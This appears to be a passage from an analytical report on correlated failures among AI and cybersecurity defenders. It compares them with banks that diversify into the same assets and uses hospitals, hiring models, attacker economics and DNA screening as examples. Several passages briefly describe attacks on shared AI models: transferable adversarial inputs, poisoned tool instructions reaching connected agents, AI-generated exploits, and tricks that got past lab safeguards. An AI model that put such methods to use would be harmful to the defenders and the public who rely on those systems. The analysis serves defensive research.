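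To limit false alarms, a busy hospital might instead run three tools and block only what at least two of them flag. If three hospitals each use a different tool, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they all use this rule with the same three tools, each fails 2.8% of the time, and they always fail together. Each hospital is safer than with one tool, but the chance that all three fail is 28 times as high.

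### When either tool can cause a failure

A security tool can also do the damage itself, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Suppose each tool independently has a 1% chance per year of bringing down every hospital that runs it. If two hospitals each run a different tool, they fail together in 0.01% of years. If both hospitals run both tools, they always fail together, in 1.99% of years. This almost doubles each hospital's risk and makes joint failure 199 times as likely.

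No hospital would add a second tool if this were the only danger. But the tools that can crash a hospital's computers are often the ones that protect them. If one serious attack reaches both hospitals every year, and the tools have the miss rates and crash risks above, the two effects combine like this:

| | One tool each | Both tools at both hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The attack gets into a given hospital | 10% | 1% |
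| A tool brings down a given hospital | 1% | 1.99% |
| A given hospital fails for either reason | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Both hospitals fail | 1.2% | 3.0% |

This is the same conflict as in banking. A hospital that considers only its own risk will buy the second tool, because that risk falls by almost three quarters, but the risk that both hospitals fail more than doubles. If a joint failure is worse than about 11 single ones, the two would be better off with one tool each. If a serious attack came only one year in ten, the second tool would raise even its buyer's risk of failure, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

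Variety inside one organization can create a similar problem, even if no tool ever crashes. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that considered this for the US Air Force. Machines inside an organization usually trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so an intruder who takes over one can often reach the rest. If half of a hospital's computers run one operating system and half run another, the intruder can attack whichever has a usable flaw. If each system independently has a 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that the hospital is vulnerable is 1.99%, compared with 1% if all its computers ran the same system.

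With the same split, a faulty update would stop only half of the hospital's machines. Differences between hospitals don't have this drawback, as long as the hospitals don't trust one another's computers. Dividing one hospital's network into separate parts also helps, but Nagaraj and Lee warn that it does little if the parts share login credentials.

### When one budget has to cover both tools

A bank that lends more to shipping companies has less to lend to farmers. A hospital faces a similar limit if its security staff have a fixed number of hours, because two tools take longer to set up and watch than one. Suppose a tool with the staff's full attention misses 10% of attacks. Two hospitals that each concentrate on a different tool still fail 10% of the time individually and 1% of the time together. If both hospitals instead divide their time equally between the same two tools, the result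 depends on how much worse each tool does with half the attention:

| Attacks missed by a tool with half the attention | Each hospital fails | Both hospitals fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 32% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 16% | 16% |

If the miss rate rises to between 10% and 32%, dividing the time makes each hospital safer but joint failure more likely. This case is the closest parallel to the bank because the harm comes from spreading a limited resource. Above 32%, dividing the time also makes each hospital less safe. The table is based on the assumption that a neglected tool misses the same attacks at both hospitals. If the misses came from each hospital's own lapses, such as an unread alert, the hospitals would fail together less often.

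Bruce Schneier (2010) argues in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the loss of attention can be serious, because one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know them less well. Adding a second system doesn't double the cost, since some of the expertise overlaps, but it does give up economies of scale. AI tools may make staff time even scarcer by producing more alerts. In the model from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, a team with limited capacity can detect more attacks by having people review only some of the AI's alerts than by having them review all of them.

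### When everyone picks the best tool

In all of these cases, the hospitals were using more than one tool. They can also become alike by each choosing the same single tool, which is monoculture and involves no diversification at all. Suppose one tool misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%, independently, and each hospital can afford only one:

| | One hospital uses each tool | Both use the better tool | Both use both tools |
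|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital fails | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Second hospital fails | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both fail | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |

Switching to the better tool halves the second hospital's own risk but makes joint failure ten times as likely. If a joint failure is worse than about three single ones, the pair would do better with different tools. The last column shows what they could achieve with a larger budget. If either tool can block an attack and neither can cause a crash, diversification removes the danger that monoculture creates. Advising AI defenders not to diversify because it was risky for banks would be wrong in this case.

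Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this in a model of hiring. Two firms take turns, in random order, choosing from the same candidates. Each can rely on its own interviewer or on an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either interviewer.

For example, let three candidates be worth 20, 10 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The interviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to represent ranking errors, the average value of each firm's hire is:

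| | Firm 2 uses its interviewer | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its interviewer** | 12.41 each | Firm 1: 12.29, Firm 2: 12.77 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | Firm 1: 12.77, Firm 2: 12.29 | 12.36 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it. They end up with 12.36 each, but would have had 12.41 each if both had kept their interviewers. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own interviewer would have judged the candidates independently and might have caught a mistake in the first firm's ranking.

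Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the interviewers are, some algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

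The loss is often small. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that in a broader version of the model, firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon Kleinberg.) The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. In the example above, the total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its interviewer, and the firms' own choices fall only 1.4% short of that.

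Hiring firms compete for the same people, but a hospital that blocks a file takes nothing from other hospitals. The hiring model is more relevant to security teams that search the same software for flaws, since a second team gains little by finding a flaw the first has already reported. Suppose one AI model finds 60% of a program's flaws and another independently finds 50%. Two teams that both use the better model will find little more than 60% between them, but would find 80% if each used a different model. If each team gets credit for every flaw it finds, both will still prefer the better model.

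### An attacker who can choose

Unlike a fall in house prices, an attacker can study what defenders have in common and go where the reward is greatest. Suppose there are 1,000 defenders, each worth $10,000 to an attacker, and that a way through a tool works on everyone who uses it. The attacker will look for a way through only if the tool's users are together worth more than the search costs.

| Number of equally used tools | Value of each tool's users | Worth attacking if a way in costs $2 million? | Worth attacking if it costs $500,000? |
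|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $3.3 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | $1 million | No | Yes |
| 25 | $400,000 | No | No |

If a way into a tool costs the attacker $2 million, using ten different tools protects everyone, because none of them is worth attacking. Diversity can't give banks this benefit. At $500,000, all ten tools are worth attacking, but the attacker has to find ten ways in instead of one and probably won't find them all at once. To deter attacks, the number of tools must be greater than the total value of the defenders divided by the cost of a way in. That means more than five tools at $2 million and more than 20 at $500,000.

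AI is probably lowering that cost. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from known flaws in a few hours, for well under $20,000. If a way in cost $20,000, any tool with more than two users in this example would be worth attacking. These exploits work only against defenders who haven't installed the fixes, but according to Healey, organizations take an average of 243 days to fix a flaw, while the first attack now comes about three hours after the flaw becomes public.

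An attacker may also need fewer distinct attacks than there are brands. Ghanem cites work showing that the more similar two models are in structure, the more often inputs designed to fool one also fool the other. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) finds that it takes fewer distinct attacks to break most of a group of models when those models have learned from the same larger model.

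Nagaraj and Lee work out when an attacker will prefer a shared AI model to an ordinary target. An attack on the shared model does *M* of damage to each of the *K* firms that use it. An attack on a single firm does *v* of damage. The shared model costs an extra *E* to attack, which includes the greater risk of being caught and punished, and the attacker values each unit of damage at λ. The attacker chooses the shared model when

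*K* > *v*/*M* + *E*/(λ*M*).

In the paper's numerical example, a criminal who wants money switches to attacking the shared model once 36 firms use it. Someone who mainly wants to cause disruption switches at five, because the extra cost matters less to an attacker who values the damage highly. The inputs are illustrative, so these numbers don't show how many firms can safely use a real model.

They then let the attacker decide how hard to try. An attack becomes more valuable and more likely as more firms use the model. As the number of firms rises from one to 100, the average damage per firm in the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.16 to 1.15, where 1 is the damage each firm suffers from a successful attack on the shared model. If the same kind of failure were an accident with a fixed 3% chance, the figure would be 0.75 for any number of firms. A model's record may also give little warning,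 because most attacks come from criminals who prefer easier targets.

These results depend on the attacker's reward growing in proportion to the number of users while the cost of getting in stays the same. The cost might well rise, since a supplier with more customers can spend more on security. The reward might also grow more slowly than the number of users. A ransomware gang, for example, has to negotiate with each victim and could struggle to deal with 1,000 at once.

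An attacker who looks for the greatest reward also gives defenders a selfish reason to differ, whereas in Wagner's two-bank model each bank's safest choice makes the two banks identical. If breaking into a tool costs the attacker $2 million and each user is worth $10,000, a defender can escape attack by moving to a tool with fewer than 200 users. But a defender worth more than $2 million by itself, as a hospital might be, is a target whatever tool it uses.

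A defender can also avoid attack by becoming harder to break into than its neighbors. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) argues that defenders therefore spend too much on private protection, because part of the benefit to them comes from diverting the attacker to someone else. He offers this as an economic argument and doesn't derive it from his formal model.

### What defenders gain by sharing a tool

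Defenders who share a tool can pool their spending on its security. Suppose each of the 1,000 defenders spends $1,000, and each dollar adds $5 to an attacker's cost for a way in. If they all share one tool, it gets $1 million of work, so a way in costs $5 million and is worth $10 million to the attacker. If they split evenly across ten tools, each tool gets $100,000 of work, so a way in costs $500,000 and is worth $1 million. The attacker doubles their money in either case, so pooling makes no difference.

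Pooling helps if a large budget buys proportionately more security than a small one. That seems likely when budgets are small, since a small supplier may be unable to afford even one good security team. It becomes less likely once a supplier has found the easy flaws and each new one takes more work. If pooling raises the cost of finding a way in above $10 million, the attacker gives up and all 1,000 defenders are safe.

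Microsoft provides the best historical example. In the early 2000s, worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, repeatedly disrupted the internet by exploiting flaws in Microsoft's software. Healey cites an estimate that they cost more than $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft took 8,500 employees off new Windows features and spent two months training them to write secure software. Healey credits these changes with making computers less vulnerable across the whole system. He also notes that the security industry was growing and that professional criminals and spies were turning to quieter methods, so Microsoft's work was not the only reason worms declined.

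Shared warnings are another advantage. Suppose an attacker tries the 1,000 defenders one at a time, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack. About 900 fall if they don't share warnings, but only nine fall on average if the first to notice can immediately protect the rest. Bono's formal model has a similar result for a single defender protecting many systems. Having more systems gives the attacker no advantage if a warning from one fully helps the others. But if warnings don't carry over and the defender's effort is spread across the systems, each one's protection shrinks towards zero as their number grows.

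However, warnings are most useful when defenders watch in different ways. If all 1,000 rely on one tool with a 10% chance of catching the attack, the tool either stops the attack at the first defender or misses it at every one. The average number that fall is back to 900, and sharing warnings doesn't help. Bono also notes an exception for attacks on a common supplier, such as SolarWinds, where the compromise reaches customers automatically. Warnings can then limit what the attacker does next but can't prevent the original break-in. He expects defenders to underinvest in shared warnings, since everyone benefits whether or not they contribute.

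A shared product also needs only one fix when someone finds a flaw. This saves work, but the fix helps only those who install it. Microsoft released a fix six months before the Slammer worm struck in January 2003, but the worm still scanned more than 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes, too fast for people to warn each other.

### The dispute over Windows

Security experts have argued about monoculture for more than 20 years. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* traces the word's use in computing to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest in 1997. The argument became much more public in September 2003, when *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to national security. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The trade association that published the report had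 opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case, but said the seven experts had reached their conclusions independently.

They distinguished having spare computers from having different kinds of computer. Spares protect against random breakdowns, but a worm that can infect one machine can infect an identical spare. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in any critical industry or government, and thought this would remove the risk of monoculture. The rule would have limited the damage from one flaw, but probably wouldn't have deterred attackers by itself. In the example of the 1,000 defenders, two equally used tools are each worth $5 million to an attacker, far more than the $2 million cost of a way in.

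Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about 10% of an organization's machines open to any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could name more than three suitable ones. Schneier helped write the 2003 report, but by 2010 he thought that it underrated the cost of diversity and that "two is little better than one." He also thought computers running the same software were less alike than the report implied, because they sit behind different firewalls and have different settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought protecting the existing systems was more important.

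The Air Force workshop took place in October 2007, when the service was about to require nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Its report separates three kinds of attack:

| What the attacker exploits | Effect of making all machines alike |
|---|---|
| A mistake in how someone set up a machine | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| A flaw in the software itself | Hurts, because one flaw opens every machine |
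| The trust that machines place in one another | Helps, because the attacker has fewer kinds of machine to choose from |

The report advised the Air Force to go ahead, partly because the participants believed, without data to confirm it, that setup mistakes were the most common weakness. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once those mistakes were gone, so they also recommended adding variety automatically. A computer can arrange each copy of a program differently in memory without changing how the program behaves for its user. An attack that relies on finding something in a particular place will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with this kind of variety was a very sensible defense.

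Microsoft had already announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code in this way, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, called it "total vindication." The two sides were by then closer than they had seemed, since automatic variety lets everyone keep the same product while making the copies look different to an attacker. But it works only some of the time, and a blocked attack can still crash the system, which may be as bad as a break-in if the system has to keep running.

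AI defenders don't yet have an equally easy and effective way to give their tools different weaknesses. The nearest equivalent is to give each copy of a model different instructions, but in the programming-contest experiments, varying the wording of the request made little difference, while varying the model mattered most. For now, defenders will probably get more variety from using different models than from changing one model's instructions.

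## How the harm from joint failure depends on what is being defended

In one of the examples, two hospitals did better when each used a different security tool than when each used both tools, but only if a joint failure was worse than about 11 single ones. For banks, joint failures are clearly worse than separate ones, because when one bank fails alone, the surviving banks can buy its loans and take over its customers. For AI defenders, how bad a joint failure is depends on what they are protecting, and sometimes it is no worse than a single failure.

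Economists have studied a similar question about how a group's protection depends on its members' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a community's protection can equal the sum of its members' contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the total work that goes into one wall, the height of that wall's lowest point, or the height of the highest of several walls.

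The same distinction matters for failures. Suppose there are 100 defenders, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year:

| How harm arises | Independent defenders | Perfectly correlated defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure harms the defender that fails | One failure a year on average, seldom more than three | One failure a year on average, but all 100 in the same year |
| Harm occurs only if every defender fails | Practically never | 1% of years |
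| Harm occurs if any defender fails | 63% of years | 1% of years |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100. Correlation makes the outcome worse in the middle row and much better in the bottom row, even though each defender is equally reliable throughout.

### When each defender guards its own property

A hospital's security team mainly protects that hospital, but security failures at ten hospitals in one week can do more harm than ten spread over a year if the victims need the same help.

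Suppose a wave of attacks reaches ten hospitals each year, each hospital has a 10% chance of having to close, and the region's repair crews can reopen two hospitals a week. A hospital that fails alone closes for one week. If all ten fail together, the last two stay closed for five weeks, and the closures total 30 weeks instead of the ten they would total if each hospital had failed alone. An average of one hospital fails each year whether or not the failures are correlated, but the average total closure time is 1.1 weeks a year with independent failures and three weeks with perfectly correlated ones. Someone who owned all ten hospitals and cared only about average closure time would therefore still want them to have different weaknesses. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* models this effect in computer networks, where shared flaws make machines fail together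 and repairs take longer.

When victims greatly outnumber repair crews, the time lost grows roughly with the square of the number of victims. In the two-bank model, that would make a joint failure four times as bad as a single one, and the best share to hold in the other bank's asset would be about 37%. Repair queues are therefore a reason to want some diversity, but not a very strong one.

Such queues do form. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached its limit on October 29, when a client in Asia reported a breach. Sygnia turned away as many victims that day as in the first six months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026), and it counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier.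 Some other firms saw little change from the previous year. No shared weakness seems to have caused the surge, but victims of a shared weakness would have joined the same queue.

Running out of substitutes can be much worse than waiting for repairs. Suppose a city has three hospitals that each treat 100 emergency patients a day and could each take 50 more. If one closes, the other two can treat all its patients. If two close, 150 patients a day have nowhere to go, and if all three close, 300 do. A single closure does almost no harm, so nearly all the harm comes from joint closures. Even a large increase in each hospital's own risk of closing could be worth accepting to avoid them.

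Other harms grow only in proportion to the number of victims. If thieves copy the patient records of ten clinics on one day, the patients are about as badly off as if the thefts had happened months apart. A shared cause can even reduce the harm per victim, because one diagnosis applies to everyone. After the CrowdStrike update, customers didn't each have to work out why their computers had crashed.

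### When one success protects everyone

When defenders share warnings, one that detects an attack can protect all the others. Suppose ten security teams each have a 50% chance of missing a new attack. All ten will miss it about 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 50% of the time if their misses are perfectly correlated. Correlation does the most harm in this case because the only benefit of having many teams is that one may detect what the others miss.

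The other defenders also have to believe the warning. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that when AI agents exchange their reasoning, one that has found a correct step can present an argument that the rest can verify. Similarly, defenders can check a sample of malicious code more easily than a bare statement that something looks wrong. If they can't check warnings quickly, false alarms become a problem. If 100 teams each independently raise a false alarm on 1% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on about 63% of days. A network that acts on every warning will miss few attacks but will often block harmless things.

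Defenders are also strongly tempted to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to collective protection, and that the problem is worse when only the best contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that free riding was greatest in this case. In Varian's model, only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does any work. Relying on one party can be efficient if its effort is sure to succeed, but detection often fails. If nine of the ten teams subscribe to the tenth team's warnings instead of looking for attacks themselves, the group misses the attack 50% of the time.

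### The common-shock floor

Real defenders are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. A simple way to represent the cases in between is to suppose that, with probability *c*, something happens that defeats every defender at once, such as an attack on a model they all use. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *N* defenders fail is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*N*.

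Adding defenders shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the total never falls below *c*. With *p* at 10%:

| Number of defenders | All fail if *c* is 1% | All fail if *c* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 1.10% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.011% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.010% |

Extra defenders make little difference once *p*^*N* is much smaller than *c*. If *c* is 1%, going from three defenders to 100 lowers the risk of total failure by a tenth of a percentage point, while halving *c* lowers it by half a point.

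Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for large fleets of AI agents, using the average harm per agent in the worst cases rather than the chance that all the agents fail. Harm from the agents' separate mishaps averages out as the fleet grows, but harm from a common shock doesn't. If a common shock has a 1% chance of happening and does $1 million of damage to each agent, then in the worst 5% of cases the average damage from the shock is $200,000 per agent, however large the fleet.

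They also prove that a floor can remain even if every agent runs a different model and no outside shock hits them all. This happens when agents defer to one another more in some conditions than in others. For example, suppose each agent's error is its own mistake plus a fraction λ of the fleet's average error. The fleet's average error is then 1/(1 − λ) times the average of the agents' own mistakes. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in an emergency, that multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5 for every agent. Security teams that stay calm because nobody else has raised an alarm could create a common exposure this way, even if they use different tools.

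### When one failure harms everyone

If a supplier of synthetic DNA fills an order for a dangerous virus, it doesn't matter much that 99 others refused. Each supplier may have only a 1% chance of filling the order, but a buyer who can try 100 of them succeeds 63% of the time if the suppliers' mistakes are independent. If the suppliers all make the same mistakes, the buyer succeeds 1% of the time, because if one supplier refuses an order, the rest will too.

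So the lesson from banking reverses. A shared screening tool that missed 10% of dangerous orders would be safer than 100 different tools that each missed 1%. It would be safer still if every supplier ran the same two tools and refused any order that either one flagged. If each tool independently missed 10%, the buyer would succeed 1% of the time. Every supplier would then be diversified in the same way, which makes joint failure more likely in Wagner's model.

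The new federal policy moves in this direction. According to NTI, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and will verify the screening tools that approved suppliers use. A gap in the list would affect every approved supplier. But a buyer who can try every supplier needs a gap at only one, so separate lists would be safer only if the common list were much worse.

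A common standard doesn't protect against suppliers that ignore it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 paper on networks of AI agents, argues that it isn't enough for the major actors to comply when the weakest component determines everyone's security. A single server that gives agents poisoned instructions for using a tool can compromise every agent that connects to it. Bank regulators can sensibly concentrate on the largest banks, but in a network of AI agents the smallest member may be the most dangerous.

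*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, disputes this view of DNA screening. There are about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. IFP argues that screening can work without covering all of them, as long as buyers can't tell which suppliers screen and a refused order could lead to a police investigation. In its model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen. IFP recommends a target of 80%.

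A simplified version of that model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a buyer picks suppliers at random, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and a refused buyer keeps trying unless the police intervene or the buyer gives up. The buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is:

| Share of suppliers that screen | Refusal never stops the buyer, independent tools | Refusal never stops the buyer, same tool | Each refusal stops the buyer half the time, independent tools | Each refusal stops the buyer half the time, same tool |
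|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 44% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 18% | 10% |

Screening by only some suppliers helps a good deal if refusals often lead to the buyer's arrest or discourage further attempts, but it is worthless if refusals have no consequences, as the weakest-link view implies. Using the same tool everywhere makes little difference until nearly all suppliers screen, because most buyers who succeed do so by finding a supplier that doesn't. For now, getting more suppliers to screen would probably help more than making their tools alike.

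IFP's main analogy is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. But if 2% of cars have transmitters, a professional thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. At the same coverage, someone who needs a single DNA order would face a risk of only 2%. The analogy therefore supports hiding the protection more than it supports protecting only a small share, and IFP's own target of 80% is consistent with that.

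The AI industry may also depend on its weakest member. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the industry, partly through the public reaction to a disaster. It predicts that developers will take too little care because their competitors would bear most of the cost. This seems to conflict with Hirshleifer's finding that underprovision is less severe when the smallest contribution determines the outcome. Varian's model helps reconcile the two. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, nobody gains by doing less than the rest. If costs and benefits differ, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone.

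Even identical defenders can settle at a low level of protection, because extra effort by one is wasted if the others don't match it. Varian shows that a legal standard of care can solve this by setting the same level for everyone and holding liable only those who fall below it. Making defenders pay for failures regardless of how careful they were doesn't generally achieve the best result in this case.

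### The effective number of defenders

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlation reduces the value of having many defenders. If *N* defenders have an average correlation of *r* between their failures, their effective number is

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 defenders count as about nine independent ones. Adding more can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is ten here.

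The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them tells a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers. The effective number is how many independent answers would give an equally precise average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to ten AI judges that picked the better of two responses. The ten judges were five models, each used with two styles of instructions, and they counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

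Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, or mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. It also doesn't give the chance that all the defenders fail. For example, two groups might each have 100 defenders, with each defender having a 1% chance of failing in a year. In the first group, a threat that defeats either everyone or nobody appears in one year in 11, and in other years the defenders fail independently. The second group has ten clusters of ten. Defenders in the same cluster share a tool and always fail together, but the clusters fail independently of each other.

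| | Occasional common threat | Ten clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 10 | 10 |
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| At least one fails | 58% | 9.6% |
| All 100 fail | 0.09% | Practically never |
| Average of the squared number of failures | 10.9 | 10.9 |

The last row matches because the effective number is based on how much the total number of failures varies. It is therefore a reasonable guide when defenders guard their own property and harm grows with the square of the number of victims, as it roughly does when victims queue for repairs, but a poor one when a single success or failure decides the outcome for everyone. For example, with an effective number of ten, the chance of total failure can be about one in 1,100 or practically zero.

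Combining AI models' judgments can also reduce errors only so far. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for a statistical model in which correlated, normally distributed variables determine whether each AI is right. If each AI is right 90% of the time and the variables have a correlation of 0.5, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of AIs is wrong 3.5% of the time.

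### Many defenders or one authority

We can use these results to work out when many defenders would do better than one central authority. Suppose the authority fails in 2% of years, leaving everyone unprotected. The alternative is 100 defenders. Each fails independently 1% of the time, and there is also a probability *c* that something defeats them all.

| How harm arises | The many defenders do better if |
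|---|---|
| Only if every defender fails | *c* is below 2% |
| Each failure harms its own defender, and harm grows with the square of the number of failures | *c* is below about 1.98% |
| Each failure harms its own defender, and harm grows in proportion | *c* is below about 1% |
| If any defender fails | Never, since at least one fails 63% of the time even when *c* is zero |

In the top row, the defenders could each miss half of all attacks and still do better than the authority, provided *c* stayed below 2%. In the bottom row, each would need an ordinary risk of failure below about 0.02%, a hundredth of the authority's.

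The answer can therefore differ between tasks, even within one organization. If ten AI laboratories each have an independent 2% chance per year of having a dangerous model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 18%, which is an argument for having fewer laboratories hold such models. But if those ten laboratories also look for signs that criminals are misusing AI, and can warn one another, there is a good argument for keeping all ten looking.

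A central authority may also share the defenders' weaknesses. If it relies on the same AI model, an attack on that model could defeat it too. If every event that defeats all the defenders would also defeat the authority, its chance of failure is at least *c*, so replacing the defenders with it would give no protection against the common shock. The case for central control is stronger if the authority can withstand events that the defenders can't.

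Experience is a slow way to find out whether *c* is low enough. If *c* is 1%, there is a 90% chance of no common shock in ten years. We would need about 300 years without one to be 95% confident that *c* was below 1%. Running the defenders' tools against the same test attacks is much faster, but 300 attacks without a joint miss would give us 95% confidence only that the tools jointly miss fewer than 1% of attacks like those in the test.

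## Which remedies from financial regulation suit AI defenders

The rules adopted after the 2008 crisis suit institutions whose losses are financial, whose accounts inspectors can check, and that can borrow from a central bank in an emergency. AI defenders mostly lack these features, so some of the rules suit them much better than others.

### Six bank rules adapted for AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes AI counterparts for six parts of Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. It covers the models that AI laboratories use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

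| Basel III mechanism | Counterpart for AI laboratories | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements that rise with risk | Riskier models need more safety testing, more audits and tighter restrictions | Nothing equivalent |
| Surcharges for globally important banks | The strictest rules apply to laboratories and computing providers whose failure would do the widest harm | A category for the most powerful general models in the EU's AI Act |
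| Countercyclical buffer | Requirements tighten when AI capabilities rise quickly and relax when progress slows | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Laboratories publish their computing use, safety results and number of incidents | Some EU requirements and voluntary reports |
| Resolution plans | Laboratories plan in advance how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model | Some company pledges to pause, which Anthropic replaced in 2026 |
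| Central banks' technical expertise | A government unit can check laboratories' claims for itself | The UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies in the US and EU |

Three scores would determine how many precautions a model needs. The first is the computing power used to train the model, multiplied by ratings of its autonomy and reach, each from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40% of its training compute. The second is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with each hour of full access to the model's internals counting as five hours through the public interface. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

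None of these scores depends on whether two laboratories' models share a flaw, and the surcharges for large banks have the same gap. Mehta deals with joint failure separately, through a government coordinator that would receive reports from every laboratory and look for signs of a common weakness, such as the same trick getting past the safeguards at two laboratories within a short period. Such a coordinator might have shortened the six days it took for news of Anthropic's discovery about Irregular's test environment to reach OpenAI, but it couldn't have helped during the previous six months, when nobody had noticed anything to report.

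Mehta concedes several limits. Auditors can't check a model's capability the way they check a figure on a balance sheet, and no market continuously prices a laboratory's risk. AI capabilities change over weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. Nobody has yet measured how closely laboratories are connected. Laboratories could also lower their scores without lowering their risk, as banks did with their own risk models, and the scheme could give false assurance. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary trial, with exercises to test whether the scores are meaningful.

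### What a reserve of money can repair

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to AI agents by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how much the agent can affect. They argue that the bank's next step, holding capital against losses worse than expected, has no AI counterpart. Capital covers loan losses dollar for dollar, but it can't undo an irreversible harm. They would replace capital with containment, which means limiting in advance what an agent can do.

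A proof shows that only prevention can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit, however much an organization spends on detection and recovery. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't stop the irreversible action in time. This assumption is realistic for the theft of patient records, because an agent can copy a database in minutes. It is less realistic for synthetic DNA, because a supplier can hold an order until someone has checked it.

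Mehta adds that AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. In a banking panic, a central bank can lend cash to sound banks that nobody else will lend to. If a dangerous AI system spreads, no authority has a comparable way to stop the damage.

Both arguments are strong when harm is irreversible, but much of what goes wrong for defenders can be reversed. Customers recovered from the CrowdStrike update within days, and Hugging Face resumed its investigation by switching to another model. Reserves helped in these cases, but they consisted of working equipment, skilled people and substitute software rather than money. Money mainly helps an organization survive until its systems work again. The British government's loan guarantee could keep Jaguar Land Rover in business, but engineers still had to repair its systems.

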